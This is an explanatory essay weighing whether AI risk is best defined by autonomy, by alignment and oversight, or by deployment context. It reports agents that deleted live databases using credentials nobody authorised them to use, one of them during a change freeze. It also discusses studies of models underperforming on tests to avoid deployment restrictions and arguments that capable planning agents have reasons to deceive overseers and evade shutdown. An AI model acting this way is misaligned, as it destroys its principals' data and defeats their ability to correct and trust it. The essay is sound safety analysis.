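# Whether AI risk is best defined by system autonomy, by alignment and human oversight, or by deployment context

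## The question and the terms it depends on

AI risk is the probability that artificial intelligence systems will cause harm, combined with the severity of that harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk in general this way, and the definition is widely accepted. The harms range from a chatbot's wrong medical advice, to cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help, to scenarios in which humanity permanently loses control of AI systems. People disagree about which property of a system to examine when judging its risk. Some examine its autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person. Others examine alignment and human oversight, meaning whether its aims match those of the people responsible for it and whether those people can stop it. Others examine its deployment context, meaning where it runs and what it can reach there.

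A single accident can support all of these positions. Companies now let AI agents (software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions in an environment to reach a goal) work on their servers. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, one such agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small firm whose software runs car rental businesses. The firm's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a routine task in a staging environment, the copy of a service that engineers use for testing. After running into a credential mismatch, it searched for an access token (a string of characters that works as a password for software), found one in an unrelated file, and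 sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. In nine seconds, the command deleted the storage volume that held the live database, along with the backups inside that volume. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, and Crane could not confirm that the data was back until the following Monday.

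For someone who defines risk by autonomy, what matters is that no person stood between the credential error and the deletion. Nobody asked for it or approved it, and nine seconds left no time to step in. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that sorts the case this way: the entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), cites the agent's "autonomous decision" as the cause of direct harm. (The entry is machine-written, and the OECD asks readers not to take it for an official view.)

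Someone who defines risk by alignment and oversight would start from the action itself, which nobody at PocketOS wanted. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, although the rule it later quoted concerns git, a tool for managing versions of code. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's diagnosis that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and the interpretation can drift. When Crane asked for a reason, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what produced its behaviour, but if the agent did act on that guess, it was pursuing a more or less acceptable aim and had its facts wrong. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues apply the term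 to any propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, which can include a careless agent as well as one with the wrong goal.

Someone who defines risk by deployment context might hardly mention the model. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over the whole account. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, carried out deletions immediately, while the dashboard for human users allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Crane and Abdelwahab agree on both points but disagree on whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane writes that every token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab writes that narrower kinds existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which one to pick. Either way, the agent could not have deleted anything with a token limited to domains.

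An approval step, an agent that kept to its rules, or a narrower token would have prevented the loss. All three explanations are true, so the case alone cannot show which makes the best definition of AI risk.

### The terms

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person's involvement. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can set it deliberately, even with the model and its tools fixed, by deciding how often the system must stop and ask. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user, from operator to observer. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on a system's tools. For example, they compare an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs continuously in the background and processes large volumes of sums that nobody checks,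 with an agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The calculator agent has more autonomy and less agency.

It is also very hard to see how the calculator agent could hurt anyone, so autonomy alone ranks these two in the wrong order. A defender of the autonomy view can answer that the comparison is unfair because it changes the tools as well as the autonomy, and that with the same tools, the unwatched agent is more dangerous. That claim is more modest than "risk is autonomy", and more plausible. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's measure also allows the "user" to be another AI agent, so a system that constantly consults other software can count as having low autonomy even when no person is involved.

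Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone allows it to. Writers often use "autonomy" in this sense too. Bengio and colleagues list the capacity to act autonomously among the capabilities that matter for severe risks, whereas Feng, McDonald and Zhang use the word to mean how a developer has set the agent up. The PocketOS agent was able to work alone whatever its settings, but it did so on a live database because of how it had been set up.

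Alignment is the match between what a system tries to do and what the people responsible for it intend. Oversight is the means by which people, or tools acting for them, observe a system and correct or stop it. Human control is people's ability to decide what a system does and to change or end it. Control can rest on alignment, since a well-aligned system may stay under control with nobody watching, or on oversight, which may keep a badly aligned system under control for as long as its errors are caught. Neither alignment nor oversight determines whose intentions count. A system that does what a fraudster intends is aligned with the fraudster, and the resulting harm is misuse, which is harm that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause.

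Deployment context means how people use a system and the technical and institutional setting in which it runs. Bengio and colleagues single out the system's access, its permissions, and the importance of the processes it is involved in. Access corresponds roughly to what other writers call affordances, the resources and opportunities in a system's environment that let it affect the world. Permissions are the authorizations people have given the system to use those affordances. At PocketOS, the token was an affordance because the agent could read the file that contained it, but no one had authorized the agent to use it. Railway's API checked only that the token was valid.

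Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on whether control can be regained; for Bengio and colleagues, regaining it must be extremely costly or impossible. This did not happen at PocketOS, where the agent was answering its user's questions soon after the deletion. Bengio and colleagues name three factors behind loss-of-control scenarios: capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them to do so, and a deployment environment that supplies the opportunity. Propensity is close to alignment, and deployment environment is the same as deployment context. Autonomy is not a separate factor, but enters partly as a capability and partly through the permissions that people grant.

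### What a definition of risk is for

People can use a definition of risk to explain a harm, predict one, classify systems for regulation, or find a remedy. A definition that works well for one of these purposes may work badly for another.

People fight over explanations of incidents because explanations tend to assign blame. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. GeekWire reports that, according to the Financial Times's sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, "not AI", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. Both accounts can be right. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (The Verge, 2026) reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off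 from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error. Amazon sells AI agents to its cloud customers, which gives it a reason to prefer an explanation based on deployment context. Yet one of its remedies was mandatory peer review for access to live systems, a measure that someone worried about autonomy would also want. Fortune (2026) adds that internal Amazon documents first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, the reference was removed before the meeting the documents were meant for.

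Prediction depends on what people can observe beforehand. An engineer could have read the PocketOS token's permissions, or noticed the missing approval step, the day before the deletion. Alignment is much harder to observe in advance. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, so good behavior in a test may not carry over to real use. A definition by alignment can therefore explain a deletion very well afterwards even if it gave nobody a way to foresee it.

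To sort AI systems, a regulator needs a property that two inspectors would agree on and that doesn't change between inspections. The place of use is easy to identify, since anyone can tell a power grid from a customer service desk, but a general-purpose model can move from one to the other without being modified. Autonomy levels also change. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, and they concede that a new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate.

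The context view offers faster remedies. A week after the deletion, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now stay reversible for 48 hours. This change required neither retraining a model nor finding out why the agent had acted as it did. Crane also asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens restricted by operation, and backups in a separate place. He regards written instructions to an agent as advice that cannot enforce anything, and an earlier case supports him. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database in July 2025 during a declared freeze on changes. But the success of a remedy does not show what caused the problem, since a fire door can contain a fire that bad wiring started. Railway's undo window leaves agents as likely as before to attempt a wrong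 deletion, and it does not help with irreversible acts, such as sending customer records to a stranger.

### Expected loss

A simple formula shows where the views differ. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented figures:

**Expected loss = actions taken × chance that an action is harmful × chance that nothing stops it × loss if it happens**

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers takes 10,000 actions a month, and on average one in 10,000 is harmful. Together, checks miss a tenth of the harmful actions, and each one they miss costs $50,000. The expected loss is 10,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.1 × $50,000, or $5,000 a month.

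People who stress autonomy focus on the number of actions, which rises when an agent doesn't have to wait for anyone, and on the chance that nothing stops a harmful one. Alignment affects the chance that an action is harmful, and oversight affects the chance that nothing stops it. The autonomy and oversight views therefore disagree partly about the same quantity, the chance that a harmful action goes unstopped. Deployment context mostly determines the size of the loss, but it also affects the chance of harm, since an agent with no means of deleting a database cannot cause that harm.

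Halving any factor halves the result, so the formula gives no reason to prefer one view over the others. In practice, it matters how far each factor can be changed and what that would require. If an undo window cuts the cost of a wrong deletion from $50,000 to $500, the expected loss drops to $50 a month. To get the same result from alignment alone, engineers would have to cut the rate of harmful actions from one in 10,000 to one in a million.

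The formula treats its factors as independent, but they are not. Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn that disengaged users may end up rubber-stamping what an agent proposes. If the company sends ten times as many actions past the same reviewer, and he now misses half of the harmful ones instead of a tenth, the expected loss rises to $250,000 a month, fifty times the original figure. At PocketOS, the account-wide token both made the deletion possible and increased the loss it caused, so two factors rose together. Abdelwahab also observes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, so harmful actions can come in runs.

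The formula also assumes that harmful actions occur at random, but an agent may choose when to act. Suppose the figure of 0.1 means that the checks are down for one hour in every ten. Random errors get through a tenth of the time. If the harmful actions all happen while the checks are down, every one gets through, and the loss is $50,000 a month even though each figure, measured separately, is the same as before. This worry has some experimental support. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

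An average is also of little use for describing a catastrophe that happens only once. A loss of $50,000 every ten months averages $5,000 a month, and a company can budget for it. A single loss of $60 million in a thousand years also averages $5,000 a month, but it would bankrupt a small firm when it happened. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others find the whole scenario implausible. The loss from extinction could not average out over later months. If serious estimates of its probability ranged from one in a hundred to one in a million, the expected loss would vary by a factor of 10,000, even before anyone had put a figure on the loss itself.

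## The view that risk rises with autonomy

Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, give the plainest statement of the autonomy view. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people grow as users hand more control to an agent, and that developers should not build agents that have full control. They assign each agent a level according to how much control the model has over the order in which the surrounding program runs its steps.

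| Level | What the model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the flow | The whole flow |
| Router | When a prepared function runs | How each function works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including the tool and its inputs | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
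| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

With each level down the table, users give less input and developers write less of the code in advance. Mitchell and colleagues consider the last step the most important. On the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can access, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can find ways to act that no developer foresaw, and might use them to override human control.

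To judge what changes from level to level, Mitchell and colleagues gathered statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified recurring benefits, settled on 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and reasoned about how each fares as autonomy increases. Some risks are inherent because they come from the underlying model and exist at every level. A language model that makes up facts will do so even as a simple processor. Other risks, including those to privacy, safety and security, are amplified because autonomy magnifies an existing weakness. Some values show a countervailing pattern, in which more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. An agent that works alone saves its user time if it is accurate, but wastes time if somebody has to trace and repair a chain of its errors.

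A value can fit more than one pattern. Inaccuracy is inherent in the model, and autonomy also amplifies it, since an early mistake feeds into later steps. If each step has a 1% chance of an error and nobody checks, a task of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one. (This treats errors as independent and assumes that the agent never catches its own, and both assumptions are rough.)

All this is a review of what people claim and expect, and it contains no measurements of harm. Mitchell and colleagues did not compare how often agents at different levels of autonomy, with the same tools and tasks, lose data or hurt someone. Such a comparison would be hard to make on their scale, because autonomy and access tend to rise together. In one of their examples, an agent could drain a bank account because its user connected it to the account for shopping. Autonomy makes that risk worse,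 but the agent could not drain the account without the connection.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" also lists some values that improve with autonomy, namely assistance, efficiency, equity and relevance, and adds that some people would include sustainability. Its appendix credits the highest level of autonomy with complete automation of complex processes, so it is odd that the conclusion finds no clear benefit of fully autonomous agents. The claim is probably that they have no benefit that a semi-autonomous agent couldn't provide at less risk. That is a reasonable position, but it depends on how much people lose by staying involved, which the paper doesn't estimate. Its historical example is a false alarm, dated in the paper to 1980, in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people exposed the error by comparing different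 warning systems. This is a good argument for keeping a person between a warning and a missile launch, but it is much less relevant to an agent that sorts invoices.

### Levels defined by the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates its five levels with the same request, model, tools and computer each time. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

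At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and does most of it while the agent suggests search queries, summarizes reports on request and completes lines of code. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, they divide the tasks, and the user can take over any of them at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who answers questions about preferences and can pause the agent or request changes, but may have no way to take over the work directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs a password or sign-off on a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read a log and use an emergency off switch.

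Feng, McDonald and Zhang recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, but they think level 5 could be justified in a sealed simulation, or where the information is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse. They do not rank the levels from good to bad. The right level depends on the setting, so someone who defines risk by deployment context could accept most of their view.

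Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose using their autonomy levels in governance through autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body (a government institute, a nonprofit or a company) a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own tests. In the proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If not, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until the agent reaches the threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

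This test conflicts with the paper's main claim that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. An agent that needs help because it is bad at the task would get a low autonomy level, and if its developer swapped in a stronger model and changed nothing else, the level would rise. A regulator reading the certificate could not tell whether an agent got a low level because it was cautious or because it was incompetent.

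The levels don't measure danger either, as the paper's own example shows. Some companies treat an AI system's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. Suppose a level 5 agent can do this and a level 4 agent can't, because it stops to wait for approval. If a user can give that approval with a single click, the two agents are about equally risky. The levels also describe how an agent is supposed to interact with people. Judging by public releases up to June 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang placed Replit's coding agent at level 3, where the user acts as a consultant. The deletion that Fortune reported came a month later. The user's role offers no protection if the agent acts without asking them.

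### One coding agent on two scales

A coding agent may make its own plan and write its own code but ask a person before it runs each command. Such an agent seems to belong at the highest level in the table from Mitchell and colleagues, since the model creates new code and the program executes it. The table has no entry for human approval. But in the text of their paper, they define full autonomy as writing and executing code beyond predefined constraints, and a person who can refuse any command keeps some control. On that reading, the agent is only semi-autonomous.

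The agent has low autonomy on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. Approval before actions is one of the controls they require at level 1, and their own example of low autonomy is a capable agent that must consult its user before each action. The agent doesn't fit level 1 exactly, because it plans for itself, as a level 4 agent would, while a level 1 user does the planning. However, a level 4 agent asks only about consequential actions.

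The results differ because the scales measure different things. Mitchell and colleagues look at how many decisions the model makes in place of code that developers wrote beforehand, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang look at how much the user has to do. If the user of the coding agent switches off the approval prompts, the agent moves up to level 4 or 5 on the scale of user roles but stays where it was in Mitchell and colleagues' table. How much protection the prompts give depends on whether people read what they approve. A program that uses a model to sort customer complaints into folders all night, unwatched, ranks low in the table, as a router, but high on the scale of user roles, because its user is an observer. If two regulators required licenses for highly autonomous agents and each used a different one of these scales, they would license different products. Older scales of automation,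 from aviation and robotics, draw other distinctions.

The choice of scale could also affect who pays when an agent causes harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, proposes using autonomy levels as a guide to assigning that liability. The proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the car is not criminally liable for the way it drives itself, and the manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. A 2018 act protects the user from civil claims. Insurers pay victims promptly and can then recover the money from the party best placed to prevent the harm.

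Interface's own five levels are based on how general an agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach. Users would normally bear liability at levels 1 to 3, and developers would bear more of it at levels 4 and 5, although the brief's summary places the start of this shift at level 3. Strict liability, which applies even to those who took every reasonable care, might suit level 5.

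For the coding agent, switching off the prompts could then shift part of the cost of a harm to the developer, even though the user switched them off. Interface warns that users may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expect to escape the consequences, and recommends that both users and developers keep some liability. The brief also acknowledges that self-driving cars in Britain need official authorization before they go on the road, while AI agents have no equivalent requirement. Its levels track who was in a position to prevent a harm, which is a sensible basis for dividing the cost but doesn't establish that harm is more likely at higher levels.

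### Counting actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) proposes regulating agents by something easier to measure, the number of actions they take in a row without human involvement. Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Existing rules often treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a warning sign. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Osogami objects that newer agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do after training, while working on a task. He thinks counting that computation wouldn't solve the problem, because agents can store results for later use, pass them to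 other agents or go on learning, which makes it unclear what counts as a single run.

His scheme begins with a list of the actions an agent may take. The developer leaves out any action that could be catastrophic by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon, so that each remaining action is harmless in normal circumstances. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low existential risk, whatever the state of the world at the start, the risk of sequences of T actions is considered low, which is acceptable. The agent may then take T actions before a person has to step in. If these longer sequences go well for long enough, their risk is also classed as very low, and the limit can rise to T + 1.

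A regulator would receive the list of actions, the autonomy limit with an explanation of how the developer counts, and the safety evidence from shorter sequences.

Osogami gives a mathematical rationale for moving from known cases to similar ones. Let g(z) be an unknown risk score for a sequence z, which is acceptable if g(z) ≤ 0. Suppose that the scores of two sequences never differ by more than the distance between them:

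**|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)**

Suppose a known sequence z′ has a safety margin of 1, meaning g(z′) ≤ −1. Then any sequence z within a distance of 1 from z′ has g(z) ≤ −1 + 1 = 0 and is acceptable.

That works if the distance is a sensible one. In the simplest version of the proposal, the distance between two sequences is the difference in their lengths. Two sequences of the same length are then at distance zero, so the inequality forces their risk scores to be equal. Sending ten birthday greetings would get the same score as sending ten phishing emails. A distance that took account of what the actions are would avoid this (Osogami mentions some), but it would be harder to put into a regulation. He doesn't present the mathematics as a guarantee, and his argument in words relies on two assumptions that he says need empirical checking: that a sequence of T − 1 actions leaves the world in a very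 low-risk state, and that no single permitted action can cause a catastrophe from there.

With 50 possible actions, there are 50^10, or about 9.8 × 10^16, different sequences of length ten. Testing them all before allowing an agent to take eleven actions in a row would take roughly 3,100 years at a million sequences per second. The evidence therefore has to come from a sample, such as the historical performance data and validation tests that Osogami suggests.

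Testing a sample of action sequences cannot rule out rare harms. If a million randomly chosen sequences cause no harm, the true rate of harmful ones could still be as high as about three in a million, by a standard statistical rule at 95% confidence. A service that runs 10,000 sequences a day could then have about eleven harmful ones a year and still be consistent with the test. That might be tolerable if the harm is mislaid files, but not if it is a catastrophe. The rule also assumes that the tested sequences resemble the later ones, which may not hold for an agent that plans, because it chooses sequences for where they lead. Osogami himself warns that such an agent may recognize a test and behave well, or behave well until a date by which it expects to be in use.

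Osogami has reasons for using a measure as crude as the number of actions an agent takes. Researchers have developed ways to judge actions by their effect on the state of the world, but these work only in simple environments such as grid worlds. Nobody can observe the full state of the real world or list in advance all the conditions that might precede a catastrophe. An agent's own actions are much easier to record, and a limit on their number can apply to any agent, regardless of how it was built. Longer sequences of actions can also reach more outcomes, including harmful ones. Osogami concedes that a particular long sequence may be harmless, and claims only that the set of dangerous sequences grows with length. He calls the limit a baseline for further research and intends it to slow the growth of autonomous capabilities.

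Osogami leaves several questions open, including how to ensure that an agent stops at its limit and which actions should count toward it. He says he has no solution for agents that happen to work together without coordinating. Deciding which actions count looks like the most serious problem. A coding agent that writes a script to delete ten thousand files and then runs it has, on one way of counting, taken two actions. Osogami holds that an agent is not ready for deployment if its list of actions is so open-ended that nobody can vouch for each one. Taken literally, this would rule out letting almost any agent use a command line without approval.

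The list of permitted actions would also rule out the agent at PocketOS. The limit on length would probably have done nothing there, because a single command deleted the data after only a few steps. Osogami is writing about extinction, so this case doesn't refute him. But much of the safety in his scheme would come from the list, which restricts what an agent can reach as much as how long it runs alone.

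### Planning and goals

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines "full autonomy" differently again, using a three-level scale from 1990. A system at level 1 achieves objectives set by people, at level 2 it adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives. AI is fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight. By this definition, an agent that works alone for a month on an assigned task is not fully autonomous.

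Adewumi and colleagues give twelve arguments for their position. The first is existential threat, because a system that can replace the goal people gave it may end up with one that is detrimental to humanity. They say seven of the others concern misaligned values, for example reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. The last four are about security, job losses, blind trust and the growing number of AI incidents. For the growth in incidents, they cite an OECD count of incidents in the news media, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose past 600 from February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched. Wider use and more press attention could explain much of that rise, and the count covers AI in general, so it's weak evidence about autonomy.

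Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments. One is that developers should concentrate on making AI friendly to humanity. They reply that most developers already try, but with training methods that produce problems such as reward hacking and flattery. Another is that AI could never change its final goal, because doing so would defeat the goal it already has. They reply that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence. Both replies are about a system's goals, and only indirectly about how long it works unattended. On weapons, they say that even a level 2 system would be enough for an existential threat if nobody responsible oversaw it, so missing oversight matters to them at least as much as the level of autonomy. Because their definition of full autonomy includes a lack of oversight, their conclusion that AI needs oversight is partly true by definition.

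Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make a more precise argument about goals in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a short article in *Science*. They consider long-term planning agents, which Osogami describes as able to plan over long periods far more effectively than humans. Such an agent might have a goal that depends on events months or years away, and would compare plans by how well they achieve it. People who might correct the agent or switch it off threaten many of these plans, so plans that get around them will often score better. If the agent is capable enough to find such a plan and has an opportunity to carry it out, it has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Cohen and colleagues argue that this incentive applies to long-term planning agents generally, not just those trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward).

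The same incentive makes testing unreliable. An agent that reveals during a test that it would take control is likely to lose its chance to do so, which gives a sufficiently capable agent a reason to behave well while being tested. If the testers give it a real opportunity to take control, the test itself becomes dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that the resources needed to build them should be strictly controlled. They also propose mandatory reporting.

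This argument holds only for a very capable agent whose goal concerns distant outcomes and differs from what people want. A weak planner wouldn't find a workable way around its supervisors, and a planner whose goal included staying correctable would have no reason to look for one. Whether developers can reliably produce an agent with such a goal is disputed, and the ban looks unnecessary to those who think they can. A ban also requires a way to decide which agents are capable enough to prohibit. According to Osogami, the only specific criterion that Cohen and colleagues suggest is the resources used in training, which is the kind of measure he considers inadequate.

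The argument is mainly about agency, not a lack of supervision, though it is often taken as support for the autonomy view. Adding supervision would not remove the incentive. If the agent had to ask before each step, it would also plan how to get its supervisor's approval, and a misleading explanation might be the easiest way. By contrast, a system with no goals about the world could run unattended for years, and so be highly autonomous in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's sense, without ever having a reason to deceive anyone. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), also writing in *Science*, warn more broadly that increases in capabilities and autonomy together may massively amplify AI's impact, with risks that include misuse and an irreversible loss of human control.

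If agency is the problem, one remedy is to build capable systems without it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), whose lead author, Yoshua Bengio, also worked on both *Science* articles, argues for a "Scientist AI" designed to explain the world and answer questions about it instead of acting in it. The hope is that such a system would provide much of the benefit of advanced AI while avoiding the main risks from loss of control.

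Even without a direct means of acting, such a system could cause harm, because its answers affect the world. Suppose a system is rewarded in training whenever its forecasts come true. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training could then favor forecasts that make themselves come true, and the system would have started to act on the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes two kinds of protection. One is to use a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so the system gains nothing by changing events. The other is to restrict the system to counterfactual questions about what would happen under conditions that may not hold, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody ever saw the forecast. These methods are meant to reduce the risk that agency emerges, and their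 success would have to be shown in practice.

### Turning tools into agents

A common reply is that people will soon turn a useful tool into an agent. Suppose a system only answers questions, such as "What command should I run next to reach this goal?" A programmer can write a short program that asks this question, runs the command, reports the result and asks again. Together, the tool and the program are an agent. This is a small change in the levels of Mitchell and colleagues, where a multi-step agent differs from a tool call mainly by a loop that lets the model decide whether to continue.

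Companies also have a strong motive to add the loop. Having a person read each answer and type each command is slow and expensive, so a company that removes that person can outpace a competitor that doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues themselves count assistance and efficiency among the values that can improve with autonomy. If companies turn non-agentic systems into agents whenever doing so is profitable, building non-agentic systems may only postpone the danger, or even hasten it by supplying better components for agents.

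Defenders of non-agentic AI can answer that a Scientist AI could help researchers learn how to build more advanced systems safely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists this among its main uses and describes it as particularly dangerous to attempt with agents. Even a temporary tool would be valuable if it produced that knowledge in time. Someone would also have to deliberately add the loop that turns the tool into an agent. Unlike the hidden goals an agent might acquire during training, the goal in that loop would be written down where others could read it, and a law could prohibit giving a tool certain goals or connecting it to certain systems.

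This answer is fairly convincing about accidents in a careful laboratory, but less so about everyone else. A short program is much easier to hide than a large training run. Controls on the resources for building agents, such as those Cohen and colleagues propose, would therefore not catch someone who already had a powerful question-answering system and added the loop at home. Developers would have to control who could use the system and what they could connect it to for as long as it remained powerful enough to pose a risk.

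## The view that risk is a failure of alignment and oversight

Cohen and colleagues' argument against long-term planning agents works only if the agent's goal differs from what people want. People who define risk by alignment and oversight consider this condition more important than anything else about the agent. In their view, autonomy is dangerous only when people trust a system with the wrong aims, because a capable system of that kind has a reason to resist correction. A system with the right aims could safely work alone for years.

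Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is a prominent proponent of this view. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) summarizes his book *Human Compatible* (2019) as arguing that the central challenge of advanced AI is to align machines' objectives with human values, and that intelligence itself is not the problem.

### The argument from wrong aims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Some intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, keeping the same goal and acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. A program meant to win a chess tournament cannot win if someone unplugs it halfway through. If it plans well enough, it therefore has the incentive that Cohen and colleagues describe, even though nobody made survival one of its goals. The same incentive applies when its developers try to correct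 a goal they got slightly wrong.

Taken literally, this applies to good goals too. A system whose goal is to cure malaria can't do so while switched off. "Right aims" therefore have to include some willingness to accept correction. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behavior.

A small example with invented figures shows why uncertainty could help. Suppose a system is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of costing the user 20. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the system proposes the action and leaves the user free to stop it, and the user knows which case is the real one, the bad action never happens and the average is 0.6 × 10, or 6. The system does best for the user by leaving the off switch alone.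 In general, if U is the action's value to the user,

**average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)**

The left side is the expected result when an informed user can veto the action, and the right side is the best the system can expect by itself. If the system is certain that the action is good, the two sides are equal and it gains nothing from a possible veto. If the user mistakenly stops half of all good actions, a system that is certain of a gain of 10 would expect only 5 from deferring. The system therefore benefits from deferring only if the user knows enough and the system remains uncertain.

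Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts the worry about wrong aims but not the usual argument for it. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a version of that argument based on training. In this version, gaining power helps with most of the many varied tasks a model is trained on, so the model learns a general tendency to seek power and carries it into the real world. Amodei thinks people mistake this vague argument for a proof. It assumes that a model pursues one narrow goal with complete consistency, but Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up many humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. Later training seems to select among these motivations more than it installs a new goal.

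Amodei still considers misalignment a real risk. He argues that models develop strange behaviors for many reasons, and that some of these behaviors will be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might learn from science fiction to expect AIs to rebel, or take a moral principle to a monstrous conclusion, but his argument doesn't depend on any one scenario. He thinks the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is enough to make an existential catastrophe plausible, though not inevitable or, from first principles, even probable.

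Several critics think Amodei dismissed the stronger argument too easily. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *on the adolescence of technology*, objects that single-minded pursuit of a goal is a conclusion people have argued for carefully, so he is wrong to call it a hidden assumption. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees that Amodei's essay does not engage with the actual arguments, and adds that it considers only modest gains in capability.

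This disagreement affects how reassuring a model's good behavior is. If training very capable systems tends to make them single-minded, each generation will be harder to correct than the last, and a good record so far means little. If bad behavior has many unrelated causes, developers can find and reduce them one at a time, although perhaps not fast enough. Amodei's firm sells these models, which gives him a reason to prefer the second view, but he also has much better access to them than most of his critics.

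Amodei classifies all this as "autonomy risks", but he asks what a powerful AI's intentions and goals are. He lists people's misuse of obedient systems, economic disruption and the indirect effects of rapid change as separate risks. So he does not claim that alignment covers every danger from AI, and this more limited view is easier to defend.

### When oversight can replace alignment

The expected-loss formula multiplies the chance that an action is harmful, which alignment lowers, by the chance that nothing stops it, which oversight lowers. Better alignment can therefore make up for weaker oversight, and vice versa. The server agent from earlier takes 10,000 actions a month, and each harmful action that gets through costs $50,000.

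| Setup | Harmful actions | Share that checks miss | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent and checks | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | $5,000 |
| Better aligned, no checks | 1 in 100,000 | All | $5,000 |
| Worse aligned, better checks | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $5,000 |

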